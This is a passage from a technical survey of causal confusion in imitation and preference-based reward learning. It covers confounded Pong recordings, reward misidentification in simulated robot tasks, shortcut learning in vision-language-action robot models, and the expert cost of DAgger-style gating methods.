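*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this reasoning to long tasks. Its Causal-DQN uses the ordinary training target for the action the demonstrator took. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward, followed by the worst next situation it can find.

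Their example is Pong with the opponent's side of the screen masked. The demonstrator sees the opponent and shoots at the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the recordings than they are. An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) trained on these recordings scored −20.8, close to the minimum, while Causal-DQN scored 21.0. Over 12 games with masked screens, DQN averaged 0.10 and Causal-DQN 1.04, on a scale where random play gets 0 and the demonstrator 1.

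This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling the confounder. A DQN that learned by playing the masked games itself, without confounded recordings, averaged only 0.13 after the same million steps, and Li and colleagues say it began to improve after about three million. Causal-DQN also gives low values to actions the demonstrator didn't take, much as CQL does, while the baselines were all ordinary DQNs, which don't. A comparison with CQL or cloning would be more informative.

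The task is easier if the log includes a proxy for the hidden variable. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies using a noisy proxy did about 65% better in its test environments than policies that ignored it. But the policies using the proxy had an extra input, so some of that gain may come from having more information.

### Learning the reward from preferences

Often nobody can write down the reward, so engineers learn it from people's choices between pairs of runs. The usual model gives each run a total reward r and sets the probability that a person prefers run B to run A at

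exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

A network learns the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise them.

Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) on three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program used a known true reward to generate 52,326 preferences per task. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

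| Task | Accuracy on unseen preferences | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one. The failure therefore came from errors in the learned reward, not from a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize it.

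The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. If that weight is 0.01 and recorded speeds go up to 5, speed adds at most 0.05 to the reward, too little to affect many comparisons. But if a policy spins at a speed of 500, speed adds 5. Optimising a policy favours behaviour that the learned reward overrates, and that behaviour can lie far outside the recorded range.

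The feeding error involved a real cause of the reward, the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a distance close to zero. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant features can't fix this error, and it did not help in the feeding task, although it greatly improved reaching.

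In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low test error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy, but that any fixed error permits a bad one for some data distributions. For example, if spinning makes up 0.1% of the data and the average error is 0.01, the learned reward could overestimate spinning by as much as 10, and a policy that always spins would receive that full excess.

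### More data, bigger networks and noisier labels

For the reaching task, increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 raised accuracy on unseen preferences from 93.9% to 96.2% and then to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward rose from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. For the feeding task, more data raised success from 5.7% to 60.3%. How Tien and colleagues produced varied runs mattered less, since adding random actions to an expert's runs worked about as well as, or better than, using runs from partly trained policies.

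Larger networks steadily improved results only on the feeding task with the most data. In one comparison, the larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward on the recorded runs but further from it on the runs the policy produced during training. Random errors in the preferences also made the policies much worse, even though accuracy stayed high.

Hiding a cause from the reward network was even more harmful. When the network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials. Observing the food was therefore necessary for judging the behaviour, even though the policy could feed the person without it.

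### What further preference queries can fix

Asking people about the learner's own runs applies DAgger's idea to rewards. Once the arm starts spinning, a person can compare a spinning run with a reaching one, and the person's preference contradicts the learned reward in the cases where the policy exploits it.

Tien and colleagues tried adding new comparisons over 50 rounds. In each round, they compared ten runs from the latest policy with one another and with the original runs, then briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. The error on unseen preferences stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They describe the test as preliminary, and longer retraining might have helped. But a preference shows only which run is better, not why. After retraining, the reward network can give a lower score to one kind of spinning and still have another fault that the policy can exploit.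 More comparisons also can't supply a cause that is missing from the network's inputs.

New comparisons correct the reward mainly in situations the current policy reaches. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. This is probably because the new policy reaches situations the comparisons never covered.

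Another option is to choose comparisons within the log more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid tasks with planted correlates, such as a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops at the goal. Their method picks the recorded run whose rank would most reduce the network's uncertainty, has it placed in an ordered list, and derives many preferences from each placement. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65, mainly because fewer of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence across the six tasks was modest. Like active sampling, the method depends on the log containing runs that distinguish the goal from its correlate.

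### Asking for the reason

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each preference between two runs. In their tests, a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, but within each task the larger cube always has the same colour. A language model turns the reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector, and the method splits the network's representation of each run into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training fits the reward from the first part to the preference and keeps the reward from the remainder equal for both runs.

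When the colours were swapped in a picking task, ordinary preference learning ranked 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the method with reasons. That method still ranked 78% correctly when reasons were given for only a quarter of the pairs. Increasing the number of preferences from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the ordinary method, while the method with reasons reached 91%.

The reason alone probably wasn't enough. The network has to learn what "larger" looks like, and if the larger cube had been red in every task, it could have learned that "larger" means red. But the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so only size matched the word in both. The experiments also took place in simulation, where a program with access to the right answer generated the reasons.

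Language models are also trained on preferences, which correlate with features such as an answer's length and style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate such features from those that determine an answer's quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call for targeted interventions when collecting preferences, to separate features that would otherwise always occur together.

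They also identify a hidden confounder in the way developers collect preferences, since users often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers, so a reward model may attribute to jargon a preference that comes from the reader's expertise. Assigning prompts to people at random would break the link between their expertise and the questions they judge, although experts and other users could still prefer different answers.

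## Do large pretrained robot policies still copy correlates?

Large pretrained robot policies still copy correlates, and often the correlate is the scene. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the cabinet", and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations by behavioral cloning. Many add a second network, the action expert, which turns the model's internal features into smooth movements. Engineers hope that the model's knowledge of words and objects will help it follow new instructions.

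People who record demonstrations tend to repeat one task many times in one scene. If every recording that shows a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can predict the movements from the image alone. The instruction made the expert choose this task, and the scene is a nuisance correlate of that choice. Engineers can't mask the scene the way they can mask the brake light, because the robot needs it to find the cabinet.

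### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, show how little training penalises this shortcut. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. A policy's lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about the action that remains given its inputs, so ignoring the instruction costs

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

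The middle term is the information the instruction adds about the action once we know the image. It can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If the image nearly determines the instruction, so that H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε for some small ε, a policy that ignores the instruction can come within ε of the lowest possible loss.

Suppose 1,000 recordings start with the same scene of a bowl, a drawer and a stove on a table. The instruction is "put the bowl in the drawer" in 990 of them and "put the bowl on the stove" in the other 10. Then H(ℓ | v) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction and heads for the drawer with probability 0.99 has only this much extra loss when it chooses where to go. But when someone asks for the stove, it goes to the drawer 99% of the time. With 500 recordings of each task, ignoring the instruction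 would add a full bit of loss.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same VLA design with and without language instructions and compared success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
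| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |

In LIBERO Goal, several tasks share a scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would get by guessing among the ten tasks. In the other LIBERO suites, each scene has one task.

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard VLA models often degenerate into policies that use only vision. The table supports a weaker claim, that most of these tests don't require language. The model trained with instructions scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, so it learned to use them where the scene alone didn't determine the task.

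### Changing the input to see what the model follows

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has more direct evidence. It covers the models π0.5 (Physical Intelligence), GR00T-N1.6 (Nvidia), and Being-H0.5. The researchers fine-tuned each model on simulated tasks and then changed the scene or the instruction.

In one task, the robot packs a fast-food order. Every training run began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one of them before the fries, so a single remaining burger became a cue to pack the fries. When a run started with only one burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries, although the instruction hadn't changed. The paper gives no success rate for this test. The models might have failed anyway because the starting state was unfamiliar, but going straight for the fries is the error this shortcut would produce.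 A policy with a long enough memory could have checked whether it had already packed a burger.

The paper does give success rates for a related test. In training, the robot packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5 succeeded in 5% of trials, GR00T-N1.6 in 15% and Being-H0.5 in none. Their success rates on the two orders from training were between 40% and 75%. They typically failed by reaching for the burger first.

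A model can also respond to an instruction without having learned what it means. In a coffee-making task with two objects, GR00T-N1.6 always chose the correct one when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it said "red" or "blue". Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, so the colour words were affecting the model's choice. In training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, and the model still moved down after the researchers put the red object on top.

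In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) planted a visual cue by training models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles. π0.5 and the smaller MiniVLA attempted the task that matched the angle in 100% of trials, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, did so in 99%. None of the three completed the instructed task in any trial. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never followed the angle, though it succeeded in only 10% of trials. The angle determined the instruction exactly in these recordings, so ε was zero for every model, and the entropy argument can't explain why the other models took the shortcut and SmolVLA didn't. Gerigk and colleagues found that the choice of vision-language model and earlier training on robot actions both made a difference.

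In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that either changes which object the robot is asked for in a familiar scene or moves the requested object. The table gives average success rates, with original LIBERO for comparison.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed instruction | Moved object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
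| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 27.3% | 11.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 24.7% | 7.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 29.6% | 31.7% |

The models failed in two ways. In a closer look at five tasks, the first three models usually went where the scene's original task would have taken them, despite the new instruction. SmolVLA was one of them, so a model that resists one visual cue may still follow another. The three π models responded to the new instruction, but they usually went to where the requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else. Their shortcut was to associate the instruction with a location, so making a model rely more on language would not necessarily help.

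Zhang and colleagues then intervened inside π0.5. By a strict count, the unaltered model reached a moved object in 29 of 200 trials. When they blocked the instruction from reaching the image features, it reached none. When they instead blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action features, the count rose to 64. The model could therefore locate the named object, but the direct route often overrode this. Their remedy strengthens the route through the image features and suppresses the direct one while the robot runs, without retraining. On the Object suite, it raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

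### Remedies that retrain the model

LangForce rewards actions that the scene alone would not predict. Besides the full policy π(a | v, ℓ), it trains a vision-only policy p(a | v), and it aims to increase

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v).

In the bowl example, a policy that always obeys would receive log₂(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits, for going to the drawer on request, and log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, for going to the stove. The average is again 0.08 bits. The bound that keeps the penalty for the shortcut small therefore also limits how much a policy can learn from this reward. If every scene had only one instruction, the reward would be zero.

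The version Lian and colleagues trained also departs from this formula. It rewards the model for predicting the instruction from features that stand in for the action, but those features come from the image alone and can't add information that isn't in the image, so it's less clear why the method works. On SimplerEnv, a simulation of real robot set-ups, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the change in network design accounted for only 2.3 points of that gain. With LangForce, a real robot picked the right vegetable and placed it correctly in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the baseline. LangForce assumes, rather than discovers, that the instruction is a cause, and it suppresses reliance on the scene.

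Task scrubbing, from Gerigk and colleagues, trains the image features against an adversary that tries to predict the task from them, much as ICIL does with the environment. Here are the results with the camera angles:

| Model | Success, angles swapped | Followed the angle | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
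| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The π0.5 averages obscure differences between training runs, as one of the three still followed the angle about 90% of the time. The image features still revealed the task after training, but Gerigk and colleagues think they changed so much during training that language became the more stable guide. Scrubbing doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading cue, but it treats every visual sign of the task as potentially misleading and needs a task label for each recording. Gerigk and colleagues tested it only with pairs of tasks. They also chose its strength partly by success on the swapped combinations, and an engineer who didn't know the shortcut couldn't choose it that way.

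*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead. It adds distracting objects to the wrist-camera images, out of the robot's way, and keeps the recorded action. It also makes the instructions more detailed and adds segments of random or failed movement, labelled with what the robot actually did. On 50 real pick-and-place cases, these changes raised π0.5's success rate from 42% to 84%. The robot reached for a distractor in 20% of trials, down from 68%, and lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing in 24%, down from 82%.

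Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised success only to 48% and barely changed either error rate, so more data of the same kind was a poor substitute for data in which the shortcut fails. Removing the wrist camera cut reaches for the distractor to 12% but also lowered success to 26%.

PerturBot suppresses shortcuts that its designers already knew about. Adding only the distractors reduced reaches for the wrong object to 36% but left lifts after an empty grasp at 80%. Keeping the recorded action when a distractor is added builds in the assumption that the distractor isn't a cause, which a person has to know beforehand.

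The accompanying test, GroundFscore, checks whether a policy responds to the right things. It combines R, how much the policy's action changes when it shouldn't, with S, the share of a required change that the policy makes:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores an input gets R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut errors on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Liu and colleagues found the required change by recording an expert from the same starting state under both conditions. This is close to asking the expert what they would do after an intervention, but the recordings are used to grade the policy, not to train it.

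Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose the last remedy in *APT*. They argue that an untrained action expert quickly learns to rely on vision and damages the language model's features in the process. They therefore teach the action expert this shortcut first, training it on images and actions alone with the vision-language model frozen, and then add instructions. On LIBERO-PRO, the version of APT that also fine-tuned the vision-language model averaged 27%, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. With unseen objects on a real robot, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and π0.5 in 11.

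Their tests also show a drawback of LangForce. It averaged 21% with changed instructions, compared with about 1% for π0.5, but only 7% with moved objects, compared with 21% for π0.5.

Zhang and colleagues later found a much smaller benefit from APT. In their tests, it scored 30.9% with changed instructions, compared with 29.6% for π0.5, but only 18.8% with moved objects, compared with 31.7% for π0.5. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, since π0.5 did far better on changed instructions in their tests than in the APT paper. APT changes the order in which the model learns to use vision and language, but it doesn't identify a cause or target a particular cue.

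### Feature search and formal adjustment

Nobody appears to have applied de Haan and colleagues' search over feature masks, or the graphical tests of imitability, to a large VLA model. The closest attempts borrow parts of the theory. *CofactVLA* (2026) draws a causal graph with a visual confounder, but its remedy compares the model's output with and without the instruction and removes what the image alone would produce. *CAG-WAM* (2026) does use backdoor adjustment, though to estimate how a candidate action would change the scene, not to find out why the expert acted. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) uses Markov blankets to separate a model's causal inputs from redundant ones. (A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, leaves nothing else useful for predicting it.)

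A mask search needs each feature to describe the same part of the scene at every time step, as Chen and colleagues assume in their search on a smaller robot policy. VLA models typically divide an image into patches, and a patch that shows a cup in one recording may show a drawer in the next. Hiding that patch therefore doesn't test any one hypothesis about what the expert responds to. The search would also require training a very large model to work with missing features and then running it under many masks.

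To use the graphical methods, someone would also have to draw the causal graph. One training mixture in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* has 924,093 recordings from six datasets, and a single graph may not fit them all.

Even with the right graph, the recordings may lack the data needed to adjust for the scene. The adjustment averages the expert's response to an instruction over all scenes, Σ p(a | ℓ, v) p(v), which requires examples of that instruction in every kind of scene. When H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, most combinations of instruction and scene never occur, and no formula can fill them in. Lian and colleagues recommend recording scenes in which several tasks are possible, but note that replacing existing data on a large scale would be expensive.

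## What does each remedy cost in expert time?

Nobody can yet rank the remedies by expert time, because most researchers measure something else. De Haan and colleagues count the expert's answers, while later work on DAgger counts takeovers or expert actions. Some remedies require extra annotation during the demonstrations, such as gaze or markers. Others replace the expert with trial runs, or with a specialist who draws a causal graph. The one direct comparison shows that a targeted search needs far fewer answers than DAgger, but nobody measured how long a person takes to give them.

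### Why a label count is not a time

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on a person who corrects a robot as

B = C · (L + I).

C is the average number of times the person takes over per episode, I is the number of actions they perform each time, and L is the time lost in switching control to the person and back, measured in time steps. If L is 50, then 100 expert actions in a single takeover take 150 steps of the person's time. Spreading those actions over 20 takeovers of five actions each takes 20 × 55, or 1,100 steps, and still adds only 100 labels to the dataset.

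The formula omits the time people spend watching. Someone who has to decide when to step in must watch the whole run, even if they never touch the controls.

### Targeted queries against DAgger

De Haan and colleagues compared DAgger with their own search, which asks the expert only about states where candidate policies disagree. The search used 20 expert answers in one MountainCar test. In the 2018 workshop version, they plot the search's results up to about 18 answers on MountainCar and 140 on Hopper. In the main text of the later paper, they report that DAgger needs hundreds of queries to achieve similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

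The appendix cited in the main text gives only "hundreds" and doesn't separate the two tasks. The workshop paper's DAgger plots extend to 1,000 queries for MountainCar and 300,000 for Hopper, which fits the main text better than the appendix does.

The comparison probably exaggerates the saving, because DAgger had a higher target. According to the appendix, DAgger needed that many queries to match a policy trained without the planted feature, but the search only partly closed the gap to that policy. The planted feature was also easy to remove with a mask, and expert queries failed on the Atari games.

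The experts were programs, so their answers took no human time. With human experts, the saving in time could be much smaller than the saving in labels. Suppose, using invented speeds, that a driver labels a continuous run by moving a steering wheel, which gives 10 labels per second. Then 30,000 labels take 50 minutes. If the driver needs 10 seconds to understand and answer each of 140 unrelated scenes, the targeted search takes about 23 minutes. It uses about 200 times fewer labels but still takes almost half as long.

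### Deciding when to call the expert

DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner reaches. Many later versions use a gate, a rule for when the expert should take over. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot and decides when to do so. Hoque and colleagues object that one person can't watch a fleet of robots this way, and that people find it hard to judge when a robot needs help.

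With other gates, the robot decides when the expert takes over. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger adds a second, lower threshold for handing control back to the robot, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and calls the expert when they disagree.

Hoque and colleagues argue that disagreement is not enough. A robot that feeds someone may know the last few centimetres before the mouth very well, but a small error there still matters. Their gate, ThriftyDAgger, therefore measures both novelty and risk:

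1. Train several policies on random resamples of the demonstrations. The novelty of a state is the variance of their actions there.
2. Train another network to estimate the chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. The risk is one minus this estimate.
3. Ask the person for a budget, such as 5% of time steps. Set each threshold at the value that 5% of the robot's past states exceed.
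4. Call the person when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
5. Hand control back when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below its past median.
6. After each episode, retrain the policy on the person's actions and update the risk network.

Either of ThriftyDAgger's two measures can trigger a call to the expert, so a 5% budget for each could produce calls in up to 10% of states like those the robot has already visited. In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance on that task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%.

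*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate that doesn't depend on the learner. It uses the expert's runs to calculate a "reach-tube", the region where the expert is likely to be at each moment. The expert takes over when the learner gets too far from the centre of this region, and hands back control once the learner is well inside it. On the half-cheetah robot, control switched 84 times before the learner solved the task, compared with 109 times for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. An appendix gives 30.5, 66 and 316 respectively for what appears to be the same measure. However, TubeDAgger's final reward on this robot was about 15% below EnsembleDAgger's.

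### When the expert should take over

Even with the same number of expert actions, the timing of the takeover affects how much the robot learns. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimelyDAgger* on a simulated drawer task where the robot struggled with an unfamiliar grasp. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of trials when the expert took over immediately, and in 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An early takeover fills much of the recording with things the robot can already do, while a very late one starts after the robot has gone wrong and may miss the behaviour it needs to learn.

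The two policies may not have taken the same amount of expert time, though. Later takeovers produce shorter recordings, so collecting the same number of actions probably requires more takeovers, and the expert needs extra time to switch into each one.

TimelyDAgger monitors the features that a VLA model passes to its action module. It calls the expert when the difference between these features and those in successful demonstrations exceeds a threshold. It then adjusts the threshold based on what the expert does next. If the expert first has to undo the robot's last movement, the call came too late, so TimelyDAgger lowers the threshold. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, the call came too early, so it raises the threshold.

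TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate after retraining in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. These were simulations in which a program replaced the expert. The competing human-gated method was also simulated, using a fixed rule that called the expert after a failure, so the results don't show how well an attentive person would have timed the takeovers.

### Success against effort

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate the robot's progress on the task, from 0 to 1, as it works. It calls the expert if progress falls almost steadily by at least 0.05 over 75 estimates, or shows no upward trend over 225. The first rule detects a dropped object, and the second detects repeated failed grasps. The same settings worked for different tasks and policies.

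To relate success to effort, Li and colleagues use the return on human effort,

ROHE = P / (1 + h),

where P is the success rate of the robot and person together, and h is the share of episodes in which the person takes over. A robot that always succeeds alone scores 1. One that needs rescuing in every episode scores at most 0.5. A pair that succeeds in 80% of episodes, with takeovers in 20%, scores 0.67.

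An experiment on a real robot arm compared three gates, including ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. Diff-DAgger calls the expert when a diffusion policy has a high training loss on its own proposed action. Each method had the same budget of expert actions per round. The table gives the robot's success rate without help after two rounds, followed by the ROHE.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
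|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80%, 0.64 | 55%, 0.51 | 70%, 0.60 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40%, 0.59 | 25%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.48 |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45%, 0.65 | 50%, 0.53 | 30%, 0.53 |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90%, 0.77 | 80%, 0.56 | 80%, 0.77 |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a difference of 5 percentage points is one trial. Across all four tasks, the robot initially succeeded in 39 of 80 trials. After two rounds, it succeeded in 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger. Li and colleagues report that the Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger gates often asked for human help during runs that were going well.

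ROHE doesn't measure time either, because a takeover counts the same whether it lasts five seconds or five minutes. In the real-robot tests, an annotator also scored rescues by judging whether the robot's situation was still recoverable when the gate called for help, without the person completing the rescue.

### A teacher that can't always help

The expert may also be a larger AI model that is billed per call. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to teach a small language model to carry out tasks on websites. GPT-4o completed only 84 of 125 tasks on one benchmark and 73 of 150 on the other. Many calls therefore produced no usable demonstration.

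When the student fails a task, the gate estimates whether the teacher can do it by checking how often the teacher succeeded on similar past tasks. If the weighted success rate is below about a third, the gate usually skips the call to the teacher. A second step keeps only the most informative parts of each demonstration for training.

The full method made 22.6% fewer teacher calls on average and cut the student's training computation by 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues describe its success as comparable to that of training without these savings. The number of successful tasks rose in one of four comparisons, from 37.5 to 40.5 out of 125, and fell in the other three by at most four tasks (from 44.5 to 40.5 out of 125 and from 50 to 46 out of 150).

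### Would a gate notice causal confusion?

A gate saves expert time by skipping states where the policy seems reliable. With causal confusion, those can be the states where the expert's label matters most. Suppose five networks learn to drive from resamples of the same video, and all learn to brake only when the brake light is on. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, all five drive on. Their actions hardly vary, so a gate based on disagreement doesn't call the expert, whereas ordinary DAgger would have collected a label for that state.

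ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate could help after a few collisions, because it also trains on the robot's own runs. But the risk network could learn its own shortcut, such as treating every frame with the light off as safe.

Gates that don't depend on the policy's confidence should do better when the confusion leaves the robot stuck. A car that stays at a green light falls behind any expert run, so it leaves the reach-tube, and its estimated progress stops rising. These gates may call the expert too late to keep the car from hitting a pedestrian, because the car can stay within the expert's usual positions and speeds until the collision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts only once there are signs of failure. The web-agent gate also responds to a failure, so it calls for help even when the student is confident, but someone or something has to detect the failure.

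Nobody appears to have tested any of these gates on a policy known to be causally confused. The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who included tasks with moved objects. VLA models often reach for where an object used to be, and TimelyDAgger's monitor was usually good at detecting failures on these tasks. But a moved object also makes the scene look unfamiliar, which could trigger the monitor regardless of what the policy had learned.

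A gate can call for help at the right times for the wrong reason. In the book-pulling task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, every test had a white background, so a gate based on the classifier that attributed failures to the stacked book might have done this. Against another background, it would probably have called for help whenever a book was on top, even if the robot could do the task without it.

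Two existing ideas could make gates more sensitive to confusion. Gupta and colleagues cite work that trains a set of policies to differ from one another, for cases where a correlate matches the expert's actions perfectly. If one policy follows the light and another follows pedestrians, they disagree when the two cues conflict. *ReCCoVER* (2022) proposes a direct test for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It changes a feature to break a suspected correlation, then compares the policy with others trained on fewer features. If the original fails and one of the others does significantly better, the test attributes the failure to causal confusion. The test takes no expert time, but it requires a simulator in which someone can set the feature, and a reward to compare the policies.

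### What each remedy needs

Most remedies in the table need little from the expert beyond demonstrations, but they require other resources instead. *Physical AI* points out that real trial runs use time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise the robot or reset it. A causal graph takes a specialist's time. The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

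| Remedy | From the expert | Needed besides | Best measured figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random objects (OREO) | Demonstrations | Nothing | Mean Atari score of 105.6%; cloning 73.2% |
| Comparing environments (ICIL) | Demonstrations in several environments | A correlate that varies between them | 85.5% agreement with doctors; cloning 78.3% |
| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | Gaze during demonstrations | An eye tracker | Atari scores 27.1% above cloning |
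| Markers and speech (Dai and colleagues) | Markers and spoken prompts | Software that finds the objects | Over 77% success; cloning about 40% in equal teaching time |
| Mask search by queries | Answers about selected states | Trial runs, separate features | 20 answers on MountainCar; DAgger needs hundreds |
| Mask search by reward (Chen and colleagues) | Demonstrations | 50 trial runs with rewards | 82% success; ordinary policy 23% |
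| Rebalancing demonstrations | Demonstrations | Trial runs | 84% success; 44% before |
| DAgger | A label for every state reached | Runs by half-trained policies | No falls in the kart game after 15 rounds |
| Noise in demonstrations (DART) | Demonstrations under disturbance | An estimate of the final policy's error | 79% success; cloning 49% |
| Gated DAgger (Reward-DAgger) | Takeovers | A progress model | 51 of 80 trials; 39 before |
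| Practice to infer a hidden context | Demonstrations | Many episodes in varied contexts | Matched DAgger on two of three control tasks |
| Inputs chosen from a causal graph | Demonstrations | A specialist's graph, practice runs | 90.7% success in an ant maze; cloning 0% |
| Instrumental variables (DML-IL) | Demonstrations | Knowledge of how long the noise lasts | 0.72 on the half-cheetah, where the noise-free expert scores 1 |
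| Residual prediction | Demonstrations | Trial runs to choose a policy | 52.0 of 100 routes; cloning 34.1 |
| Preferences with reasons | Choices between runs, with reasons | A language model | 82% of pairs ranked correctly; 60% without reasons |
| Distractors and other added data (PerturBot) | Demonstrations | Knowledge of the likely shortcuts | 84% success; 42% before |
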